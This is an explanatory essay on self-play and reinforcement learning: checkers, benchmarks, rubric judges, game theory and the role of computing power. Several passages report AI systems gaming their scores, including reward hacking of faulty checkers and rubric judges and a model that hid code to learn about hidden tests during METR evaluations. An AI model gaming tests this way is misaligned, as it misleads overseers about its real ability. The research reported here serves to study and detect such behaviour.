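Go meets the first four conditions. A single game ends only in a win or a loss, but a player's average over many games provides a finer score. An essay fails the first condition, and a new diet fails the second. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but Wei notes that finding out whether the diet does people good would take years.

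People can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. An answer key makes a mathematics competition trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests saves a programmer from reading every line of a solution. So a domain may become trainable because somebody wrote the tests, with no change in the algorithms or the chips.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But he also says that a benchmark would struggle to become popular if it failed any of the first four conditions. Benchmarks therefore largely leave out tasks that nobody can check, so they are weak evidence about those tasks. Easy checking is also not enough, since a proof checker gives no useful guidance to a program that never finds a proof.

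Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, surveyed research on self-play with language models and found it concentrated in domains where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming. They attribute this to verifier's law. The pattern fits the law, but it would also appear if researchers preferred domains where they could easily measure their results. It doesn't show that self-play fails in other domains, because researchers may have avoided them without testing it there.

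The survey also suggests how a missing score could hurt self-play in particular. In this kind of self-play, a language model often writes its own practice problems, and their difficulty has to be measured. If a checker grades the answers, the model's success rate measures the difficulty. Otherwise, the problems may swing between trivial and impossible.

Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenSIR*, tried to get around this in mathematics. Their model alternates between two roles, a teacher that writes problems and a student that attempts each one several times. The student's most common answer counts as correct. The teacher receives the highest rewards for problems on which the student's attempts partly agree, and for problems unlike earlier ones. Starting from the single problem "What is 1+1?", the method raised average scores on seven mathematics tests by 3.6 points for ordinary chat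 models and 3.1 points for models already trained to reason. Earlier self-play methods had improved such models little or made them worse.

The gains are real but modest, and the method rewards a model that makes the same mistake every time. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty scoring, report that a model's most common answer was wrong on 26% of the problems in one standard test and 73% in a harder one. In one training run that rewarded the most common answer, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the model's own score kept rising.

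### A checker that is almost always right

Suppose a model solves 0.1% of a set of hard problems, and the checker passes every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. In 100,000 attempts, the model produces 100 right answers and 99,900 wrong ones. The checker passes all 100 right answers and about 999 wrong ones, so about 91% of the answers that training reinforces are wrong.

The same checker does much less harm on easier problems:

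| Attempts that are right | Rewarded answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

False passes therefore matter most on problems near the limit of a model's ability, where self-play must make progress to go beyond what people already know.

Even at 91%, the model can still improve, because a right answer is 100 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a common training method in which a model attempts each problem several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Let *w* be the share of attempts that are wrong, and let *g* be the pass rate of right answers minus the pass rate of wrong ones. In their simplified model, *w* changes at the rate

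dw/dt = −η · (g/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

where η sets the size of each training step and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *g* is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If *g* is zero, there is no systematic change, and if it is negative the model gets worse. In the example *g* is 0.99, so the model should learn. The false passes do raise σ from about 0.03 to 0.10, which means that learning starts at about 30% of the speed it would have with a perfect checker. The formula also gives no improvement at all when every attempt is wrong, as with a program that never finds a proof.

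Experiments support the idea that models can tolerate a lot of random error. Rad and colleagues trained a model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards, and it switched from improving to getting worse at about the point the formula predicts. Gupta and Joshi describe a model whose rewards were reversed on 40% of questions. Its score on a mathematics test still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% with correct rewards.

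The formula assumes that false passes happen at random. Suppose instead that the same 1% of wrong answers pass because they all contain a certain phrase. An answer with the phrase passes every time, just as a right answer does, and at the start the model produces ten times as many of these as right answers. Training may then lead the model to use the phrase in every answer without solving anything. Researchers call this reward hacking: raising the score in a way its designers did not intend.

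In one of the experiments that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, a checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model trained with it ended up solving 0.6% of arithmetic problems, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. When this kind of false pass worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often an error occurs matters less than whether the model can find and repeat it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes adjusting the training for the checker's known error rates. This helps with some kinds of error, but nobody has tested it against errors that a model can exploit.

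### Faulty scores in programming

A computer can run a set of tests on a program in seconds, but two findings from the summer of 2026 show that the results are a less reliable score than they seem.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit published in July, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark are broken. The benchmark's 731 public tasks come from the histories of real software projects, and a model has to add a feature so that hidden tests pass and nothing else breaks. A review by AI agents and researchers put the share of broken tasks at 27.4%, and experienced engineers, five to a task, put it at 34.1%. Some tests reject good work because they demand details that the task description never mentions. Others check so little that incomplete work passes, which the engineers considered the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.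 Some descriptions leave out requirements or point to the wrong behavior.

The best models' pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Models may have passed some of these by remembering or copying solutions. When OpenAI dropped the benchmark's predecessor, it explained in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that models which had seen the problems in training had extra information that helped them pass vaguely specified tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ratings firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24%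 of the tasks unsolvable, in some cases because a test required the exact name that the original programmer had chosen.

These tests were meant for measuring models, and developers may write better ones for training. But training also gives a model many more chances to find a fault in the tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on SWE-bench Verified in which, for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated search found a solution that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

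The other finding is that the research organisation METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR tested the model in June to estimate its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

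| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of attempts. METR does not consider any of them robust. It adds that a model's instructions can affect how often it cheats, so the results don't show that faulty scores in training caused the cheating. They do show that a passed test can mean very different things. AI programming has still advanced quickly, so a score can be useful without being fully reliable.

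### Rubrics and model judges

For open-ended work, developers have turned to other models to score answers. A learned reward model uses examples of human choices to predict which answers people would prefer. A model judge is a language model instructed to grade answers. Both can score an answer on its style rather than its quality. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone could be misleading. Average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, no better than guessing. It rose to between 64% and 84% when the models were given a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain.

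Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such checklists for training. For each question in medicine or science, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. In one version of the method, a judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight, from 0.3 for an optional point to 1.0 for an essential one. A test suite fits the same formula as a rubric with one criterion. In the version that worked best, the judge saw the whole checklist and gave a single overall grade.

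On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, that version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a version trained with a judge that had no rubric. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, was up to 7%. The smaller gain is stronger evidence because GPQA-Diamond has right answers. GPT-4o-mini graded HealthBench and had also supplied the rewards in training, so some of the larger gain may have come from learning to produce answers that this particular model scores highly.

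Several of the same researchers later found evidence of this problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with a stronger judge. Three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers. The team measured the share of criteria newly met according to each model's own judge that all three outside judges rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge. A common mistake was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

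Even after training with the strong judge, outside judges preferred the trained model when they saw the rubric and the untrained one when they did not. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. The rubrics mostly gave credit for including particular points, so a model could raise its score by adding claims, even if the judge applied the rubric perfectly.

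The results outside medicine are more encouraging. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also compared trained and untrained models using two judges that were not given a rubric. In medicine, one judge preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. The judges disagreed about science, but both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing. Rubrics may therefore work well for some open-ended tasks, though the judges were language models too and could share preferences that people do not have.

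A disagreement between two judges doesn't prove reward hacking, since one may be more lenient. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore has both the training judge and a stronger judge grade the model every 20 steps. A constant difference in leniency would keep the gap between their scores the same, so a widening gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge.

Model judges can also supplement a checker where one exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that used exact checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. It did better with both than with either alone. Other researchers use rubrics to penalise faulty mathematical reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

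### How far scoring and simulation overlap

Wei equates the ability to verify solutions with the ability to build an environment for reinforcement learning, so by his definition the simulator and the score are both parts of the environment. His conditions also cover some of what a simulator does. Checking a robot's plan for loading a plate, for example, requires carrying it out, which takes about a minute in the real world and perhaps a fraction of a second in a good simulator. Under Wei's law, the plan counts as slow to verify, and Finn would describe the same problem as a missing simulator.

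The same is true wherever the goal is clear but the result takes a long time to appear. A program that could accurately simulate a diet's effects on thousands of people over ten years would also supply most of the score.

Where quality depends on people's opinions, a reward model in effect simulates the people who would judge the work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Training can raise the score by improving quality or by exploiting the bias, just as it can exploit errors in simulated physics. When the team deliberately gave judges eight biases, models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps according to Gupta and Joshi.

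But a simulator cannot supply a standard that people have not agreed on. The residents of a town choosing between a cheap bridge and a handsome one could know exactly how each would age and still disagree about which to build. A simulation of the residents might predict their vote, but somebody would still have to decide whether that vote should outweigh the engineers' advice or the interests of people who will use the bridge in fifty years.

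## The view that the algorithms are limited

Even with a perfect simulator and perfect scoring, a learning algorithm must find a strategy that works with players unlike itself and identify which actions led to a result. Its network must also be able to represent what there is to learn. Researchers who think the algorithms are limited have found problems with all three, sometimes in children's games.

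### What the zero-sum guarantee promises

A self-play program trains against copies of itself and then has to play opponents it has not trained against. A short proof shows that this can work in two-player zero-sum games.

Let u(x, y) be the first player's average winnings when she plays strategy x and her opponent plays y. Suppose the pair (x*, y*) is an equilibrium, and call her winnings there v, the value of the game. Her opponent cannot gain by changing his strategy alone. Since his gain is her loss, no change of his can push her below v:

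u(x*, y) ≥ v for every y

In a game where both sides have equal chances, v is zero, so a player who has found x* at least breaks even on average against anybody. All equilibria of such a game also have the same value, so it doesn't matter which one self-play finds.

The guarantee sets only a minimum result. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even against someone who always plays rock, but could win every round by playing paper. Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a Go program could likewise do better by exploiting an opponent's known habit. AlphaGo's designers aimed for the safe strategy instead, and no human style seems able to beat it.

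The proof also applies only to games with exactly two players. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and the odd one out pays the other two a dollar each. If all three choose at random, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, and everyone breaks even on average. But against two opponents who always show heads, the random player is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of a dollar a round.

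### Choosing a side of the road

When players share an interest, self-play can go wrong in a simpler way. Two cars approach each other on a narrow road, and each keeps left or right. Both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they collide.

If a program keeps right 51% of the time, then against a copy of itself, keeping right succeeds 51% of the time and keeping left 49%. Training therefore makes the program keep right more often, which makes keeping right better still, until the program always keeps right. A program that starts at 49% ends up always keeping left. A randomly initialised program is equally likely to start above or below 50%, so about half of independent training runs produce programs that keep right, and the rest produce programs that keep left.

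Every self-play run finishes with a perfect training score, but half of the finished programs have learned to drive on the left. In a country that drives on the right, those programs collide with every human driver they meet. "Both left" and "both right" are each an equilibrium, but a driver following one crashes into a driver following the other. This mismatch can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another always gives an equilibrium.

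More chips would produce more runs with the same even split, and more exact physics would only make the simulated collisions more accurate. The program lacks one fact about people, which is the convention they follow. Real traffic has many conventions, such as who yields at a merge and what a flash of the headlights means. If there were ten independent conventions with two options each, self-play would match all ten in about one run in 1,024.

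A more capable algorithm could try to work out the convention from its partner's behaviour. Jang's example is Go with two players on each side. A program playing this version would need to remember how its partner has played and build a model of that partner, whereas in ordinary Go it needs only the current position.

### Diplomacy and human data

The board game Diplomacy was a harder test. Seven players command the armies and fleets of the European powers before the First World War. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Since all units are equally strong, a player can rarely advance without support from another player. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

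For *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained programs to play the game without any human data. Their program reached superhuman strength in a two-player variant. In the full game, the same general method produced a program whose strategy was incompatible with those of programs first trained on human games. The team took this as strong evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria, and suggested that self-play alone might not be enough to reach superhuman play. Because the rules for moving and fighting are the same in both versions, the comparison isolates the effect of the number of players unusually well.

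The following year several of the same researchers repaired the problem in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They first trained a network to imitate human players. Then they ran self-play with a penalty for moving away from that network, roughly

objective = expected score − λ · D(π, τ)

where π is the program's policy, τ is the imitation of human play, D measures how far apart the two are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ at zero this is ordinary self-play, and with a very large λ it is imitation. In between, the program can look for stronger moves among those that human players would understand. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of the program had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games.

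The program beat the people, so the human data cannot have supplied all of its skill. The data probably supplied the conventions, as a single look at human traffic would for the car. In the thought experiment that gives researchers in 2018 one missing input, a large part of this repair would count as data and a smaller part as a better algorithm.

### Deal or No Deal

Theory does not guarantee that self-play will work outside two-player zero-sum games, but it may still work there. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) tested this with language models in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, using a negotiation game called Deal or No Deal. Two players divide a set of items that each values differently, and neither knows the other's values, so they have to talk. The researchers varied how far the players' interests aligned by giving each player only the value of its own share,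 the total value of both shares, or its own value minus the other player's.

The training method was crude. A model negotiated with a copy of itself, and the researchers trained it to imitate the conversations that scored well, then repeated the process. Its scores in self-play rose to between 14 and 17 times the original level. The trained models also scored 2.5 to 6 times as much as the untrained ones when they played with people, in both cooperative and competitive play, which suggests that the copies had not simply developed a private code that no person could follow.

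A fourteenfold rise is possible only from a very low starting score. A model that often fails to conclude a valid deal can gain a lot just by learning to conclude one, so the result is weaker evidence of bargaining skill than the multiples suggest. Unlike the car on the narrow road, the models had also learned English and many human conventions from human writing, and a few rounds of self-play did not erase those conventions. Like the Diplomacy programs, they did well with people after starting from human data. It is unclear how long such conventions would survive much heavier self-play.

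### Why tree search suits Go and not free text

A game of Go under computer scoring can last about 300 moves, with up to 361 possible placements at each, so a complete tree would have about 361³⁰⁰ branches, a number with more than 760 digits. AlphaZero's search is manageable because the policy network reduces the tree's breadth by proposing a few plausible moves, and the value function reduces its depth by judging a position without playing to the end. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast discussion, both reductions are difficult for free text.

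AlphaZero's search runs 800 simulations per move, enough to try every placement on an empty Go board twice. A language model chooses each token, which is a word or piece of a word, from a typical vocabulary of around 100,000, so 800 simulations would leave more than 99% of the options untried.

| | Go | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Options at each step | At most 361 | About 100,000 |
| Sequences of three steps | About 47 million | 10¹⁵ |
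| Share of options that 800 excursions can try once | All | Under 1% |

This affects training as well as play, because AlphaZero's network is trained on the search's visit counts. If most continuations receive one visit or none, the counts add little to what the network already predicted.

The number of possible tokens at each step might be manageable on its own, because a pretrained model can rule out most of them as absurd. But even if the model proposes only five tokens at each step, a 20-token sentence has about 95 trillion possible versions. The search therefore needs a good value function to drop bad beginnings early.

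In Go, a value function is fairly easy to learn, because the program can start with nearly full boards and work backwards. Jang said that on a small board even 50,000 games of random moves teach a network to judge late positions quite well. Random typing would practically never produce a finished proof or a working program, so there would be nothing to work backwards from. Positions in Go also recur, because the same stones placed in a different order give the same board. With half-written arguments, a network has to learn that different words can make the same point. A half-written argument can also look excellent even when a later step is impossible.

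Searching over whole sentences or steps of an argument would make the tree shallower, but there would be many more options at each step, and the program would still need to judge unfinished work. The podcast discussion mentions a team that tried tree search on a language model and explained in its paper why it gave up. Most developers have the model write complete answers and reinforce the good ones. This avoids the search but loses the guidance that AlphaZero's search provides at every move.

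### One useful move in 7,650

Jang learned the value of that advice from a mistake in his own program. He had it play against KataGo, the open-source Go program, and trained it to imitate the moves of whichever program won. Its win rate climbed to about 50% and stayed there through weeks of work.

His explanation uses two evenly matched players and 100 games of 300 moves, 150 by each player. By luck, one player wins 51 games. In 50 of them it plays no better than usual, and in the other it makes one move that is better than its normal play. The winner makes 51 × 150 = 7,650 moves in those games, so imitating them all means training on one useful example and 7,649 from which the player learns nothing.

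The neutral examples still add some noise. Training on a move makes that move more likely, even if the player chose it at random from two equally good options. These changes cancel out on average, but not within any particular batch.

### How noise grows with the length of a game

Jang said that the variance of the training signal (the average squared size of its random error) grows with the square of the number of moves. This is too pessimistic for a single win-or-loss result, where different assumptions apply.

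Take one parameter θ of the network. For each move *t*, let sₜ be the slope of log π(aₜ), the logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the chosen move, as θ changes. It tells training which way to shift θ to make that move more likely. The simplest method multiplies the final result R by the sum of these slopes:

g = R · (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T)

Here T is the number of moves the player makes. Three assumptions matter:

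- the program sampled the moves from the policy it is now training;
- each slope has a variance of at most σ²;
- there is one result at the end, and R lies between −1 and 1.

The probabilities of all possible moves add up to 1, so making some likelier makes others less likely, and the average slope at each move is exactly zero whatever happened before. It follows that the slopes of different moves are uncorrelated. When we square the sum, the cross terms sₜsᵤ average out to zero and only the T squares remain. Since R² is at most 1, multiplying by R cannot make the total larger:

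Var(g) ≤ E[(s₁ + … + s_T)²] ≤ Tσ²

The variance therefore grows at most in proportion to the length of the game.

Jang's quadratic growth can occur when an assumption fails. If every move earns its own random reward, with mean zero and variance ρ², and training credits every move with the total, then the average of R² is Tρ² and the variance of g is about T²ρ²σ². The growth can also be quadratic when the moves come from a policy other than the one being trained. The average slope is then no longer zero, and a difference in style can push θ the same way at every move, so the pushes add up instead of cancelling. This may have applied to Jang's program, because he sometimes trained it on KataGo's winning moves.

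Even with linear growth, learning takes many games. For example, a player might face 150 choices between two options and pick each option with equal probability. In one choice, the better option raises the chance of winning from 30% to 70%, and the other 149 choices make no difference. If θ shifts all the choices in the same way, each slope is +½ or −½. With R equal to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the average push in the right direction is 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. It takes about 1,875 games to average the noise down to the size of the signal.

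| Choices per game | Games needed | Choices played in total |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1,875 | 281,250 |
| 300 | 3,750 | 1,125,000 |
| 600 | 7,500 | 4,500,000 |

Doubling the length of a game doubles the number of games needed, and each game is also twice as long, so the total amount of play grows with the square of the length. Jang's practical conclusion therefore still holds.

Better algorithms can reduce this variance. Subtracting the average result from R, so that a win counts as +½ and a loss as −½, leaves the average push unchanged and halves the variance in this example. A value function can reduce it further by crediting each move with the change in the estimated chance of winning. If the estimate were accurate, it would change sharply at the decisive choice and barely at the others. But it would have to be accurate for unfinished games, and the same requirement makes search on text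 so difficult.

Developers often treat a language model's whole answer as one action, but this does not remove the problem. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is the sum of theirs, and with a single final reward, g is the same either way. Jang instead attributed the success of reinforcement learning on language models to pretraining, which has already taught them so much that they need little exploration to reach a good answer. Each attempt still provides little information, since a pass or a fail conveys at most one bit, but a model that often succeeds receives that signal regularly.

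### Nim, a game that a network fails to see through

Self-play training falls short even in some small two-player games where the simulator and the score are perfect, the players have opposite interests, and tree search is suitable. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) studies Nim, one of the simplest of these games. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap among several, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

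Mathematicians have known the perfect strategy for more than a century. Write each heap's size as a sum of 8s, 4s, 2s and 1s, then count how often each appears. This is the starting position with five heaps:

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. If any is odd, she can win by making them all even. Here the counts of 8s and 1s are odd, and removing the whole heap of nine makes both even.

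Neural networks find it notoriously hard to learn parity, whether a count is odd or even, from examples. If part of a Go board is covered, the rest still gives a fair idea of who is ahead, but if one heap is covered in a large game of Nim, the rest may give no idea at all, because the hidden heap can turn any count from even to odd. A network that learns by refining rough guesses therefore has none to start from in Nim.

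Zhou and Riis built an AlphaZero-style program with a network designed for sequences and trained it on three board sizes. They then compared its evaluations with the known solution.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Search excursions per move | Positions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50%, as good as guessing |

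With seven heaps, its preferred moves were also hardly better than random ones. Yet its rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off. Zhou and Riis therefore distinguish a champion, who wins from the usual starting position, from an expert, who finds the best move in any position. A champion can steer the game towards positions it has memorised. On a board with one heap of two and a hundred heaps of one, memorising the opening move is easy, but playing well from an arbitrary later position requires knowing whether the number of remaining heaps is odd or even.

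More search did not always help. In one five-heap position, the policy network gave 97.4% of its probability to taking eight counters from the largest heap, but the only winning move was to take seven. After more than four million excursions, the search had tried the winning move about nine times. The search's exploration bonus depends on the network's probabilities, so a network that is confident in a wrong move can keep the search away from the right one almost indefinitely. In a six-heap position where the network was less confident, the search found the only winning move within 65,536 excursions.

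### Whether the network or the training is to blame

To find the cause, Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments on the five-heap board. In one, they replaced the neural network with a table that had a separate entry for every position. A table can store any strategy, but it learns nothing about one position from another. It reached about 80% accuracy and chose moves about twice as accurately as the network. In the other, they gave each player separate heaps. This removes parity from the game, and the best plan is to take one counter at a time. The ordinary network learned this within ten rounds.

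These results support the view that parity is the obstacle, though less firmly than Zhou and Riis suggest. The table was no better than the network at judging who was winning. The experiment also used five heaps, where the network did best, rather than seven, where it collapsed. The game with separate heaps is so easy that it mainly shows that the program works. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that their network treats the order of the heaps as meaningful, although it isn't, and that they did not try a wide range of alternatives.

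Nim is also an extreme case. Zhou and Riis built a chess position that works like a small game of Nim and gave it to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The program's policy network gave a losing move a probability of 50.4%, but its search corrected this almost at once. In another position, from a real game, the program examined over a million positions and still missed a forced checkmate in five moves, which a conventional chess program would typically find almost instantly. Leela Chess Zero still beats nearly everybody. Queen Mary University of London, where Riis works, says in its account of the research that the results do not diminish what self-play achieved in chess and Go.

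### Chomp and Connect Four

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) reached a partly different diagnosis in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*. They studied Chomp and Connect Four, which both have exact solvers, so they could check every move. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square from a rectangular bar of chocolate, which removes that square and everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to eat the poisoned top-left corner loses. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of six rows and seven columns and try to line up four.

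The program played perfectly in its recorded Chomp games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards. On square boards, the first player can win by biting off everything except the top row and the left column, then copying each of the opponent's bites on the other arm. The program found this strategy by itself. The strategy does not work on 9×10 and 10×11 boards, where no comparable rule is known, and the program chose a wrong opening move in every test game on those boards.

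The team then trained a second version with the same network, search and number of games. They changed only the training loss, adding a term that rewarded the network for predicting the solver's best moves.

| Game | Best moves, self-play alone | Best moves, with the solver's help | Flawless games with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10 | 61% | 95% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp 10×11 | 47% | 100% | 60 of 60 |
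| Connect Four | 79% | 85% | 0 of 60 |

Self-play alone produced no flawless games. In Chomp, the same network could evidently represent near-perfect play once it was given the answers, so the problem there was what it learned from self-play. The Nim results suggest that the network itself is the problem. Both findings can be true, since Chomp's winning moves may be easier for a network to store than parity in Nim, but just as hard to discover.

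Even the version that received help was closer to a champion than an expert. It never made a mistake from the usual start on the 10×11 board, but it found the best move in only 83% of randomly chosen positions.

Part of the trouble may come from misleading results. The rules decide exactly who won a game, but a player can win from a theoretically lost position if the opponent blunders, and training then labels that position as good. This happened to 14% of the lost positions in the program's Connect Four games. In Chomp it happened to only 3% to 4%, although the play was worse, so mislabelling cannot explain everything.

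The Chomp programs played 7,000 training games and the Connect Four programs 14,000, while AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, so a defender of computing power could argue that the experiment was too small. Kong and colleagues agree that they have not isolated the cause. But Chomp is also a far smaller game than chess. A 9×10 board allows only 92,378 positions, and 7,000 games of about 20 moves pass through some 140,000, counting repeats. A method that needs many more games than that to learn its opening move learns inefficiently from them, even if more chips would eventually make up for it.

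### When a generic method is enough

Limits like these have led researchers to invent specialised algorithms, which have sometimes turned out to be unnecessary. Games with hidden information are the best-documented case. In these games, simple self-play can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, and end up with one that a clever opponent beats every time. Researchers responded with methods that converge on an equilibrium, at least in their exact form. In fictitious play, for instance, each new strategy is the best reply to the average of all earlier ones. These methods need a lot of computation because finding each best reply is a full reinforcement learning problem.

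Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that the simple methods had lost earlier comparisons because nobody had tuned them properly. They tested policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards actions that earned more reward. One of the three they used, magnetic mirror descent, chooses its next policy by maximising

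E[q(a)] − α · D(π, ρ) − (1/η) · D(π, πₜ)

The first term is the expected value of the action. The second penalises distance from a fixed reference policy ρ, and the third penalises a large change from the current policy πₜ. If ρ is completely random play, the second term keeps the policy from favouring rock, paper or scissors too heavily, which can make play spiral towards the even mixture instead of cycling endlessly. The Diplomacy programs used the same kind of penalty with imitated human play as the reference. PPO, a general-purpose method from 2017, has terms with much the same effect.

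The test covered seven algorithms in five games, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. For each pairing of algorithm and game, the team tried 50 settings three times each, then ran the best five settings ten more times each, for 7,000 runs in total. They measured exploitability, the average amount that the strongest possible opponent would win when playing each side half the time. It is zero exactly when the strategies form an equilibrium.

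The specialised algorithms did not outperform the generic ones in any of the five games, and mostly did clearly worse. In direct matches of Liar's Dice, where always winning would score 1, the generic methods averaged 0.09 against the best specialised method in those matches and 0.49 against the worst. The settings that worked for the generic methods kept more randomness in the policy than is usual in single-player problems, which may be why earlier researchers missed those settings.

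Rudolph and colleagues stress that they have not proved their hypothesis. Four of the five games resemble one another, they tested only one version of each specialised approach, and every run stopped at ten million steps. All five games are also two-player and zero-sum, so the results aren't evidence about self-driving cars, which have to share the road with people.

These results do, though, weaken the case that researchers in 2018 were waiting for a better algorithm, at least for the class of games where the guarantee holds. PPO already existed but lacked the right settings. Testing all seven algorithms on five fairly small games, including the search for good settings, took more than 345,000 processor-hours, or about 39 years on a single processor.

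## The view that computing power is missing

AlphaZero's main ideas were older than the hardware that made them work, as Samuel's and Tesauro's programs show. People who think computing power was the missing input expect known methods to succeed in other domains too, after decades of failure, once somebody can run them for long enough.

The timing of self-play's greatest success fits this view. Dwarkesh told Jang that the computing power used to train the world's leading AI models rises smoothly from year to year, with the huge exception of AlphaGo Zero. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, far more than any other model of its time.

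### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta, gave this view its best-known form in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which Michael Nielsen quotes at length in a set of critical notes. Sutton argues that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then stalls, and a more general method that uses far more computation for search and learning overtakes those programs. He attributes this pattern to the length of research projects, because computing power hardly seems to change over a few years and adding human knowledge therefore looks like the best way to improve a program. The general method wins slightly later, once computation has become much cheaper.

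One of Sutton's examples is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching about 200 million positions a second. Nielsen replies that Deep Blue also judged those positions by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert analysis. One feature, about rooks standing behind a pawn that could capture another pawn, was critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. Sutton's claim is about what works ultimately, which could mean in five years or a hundred, so even if he is right, it can't explain why self-play spread slowly in the years after 2018.

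In some sciences, built-in knowledge still seems to matter a great deal. The physicist Kyle Cranmer, whom Nielsen quotes, says that certain problems in lattice field theory, which models subatomic particles on a grid, are nearly hopeless for ordinary neural networks but become workable once the network has the symmetries of the physics built in. For example, rotating a molecule does not change its energy. A network with that fact built in can learn from one orientation what a general network has to learn from many. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agrees, and suggests that the bitter lesson applies mainly where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

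### What computation bought in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra computation improves playing strength in self-play. He used Hex because a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. He rated the snapshots by playing them against each other, using a program that plays these boards perfectly as the reference point. For each board, he plotted the best rating any network reached with a given amount of computation.

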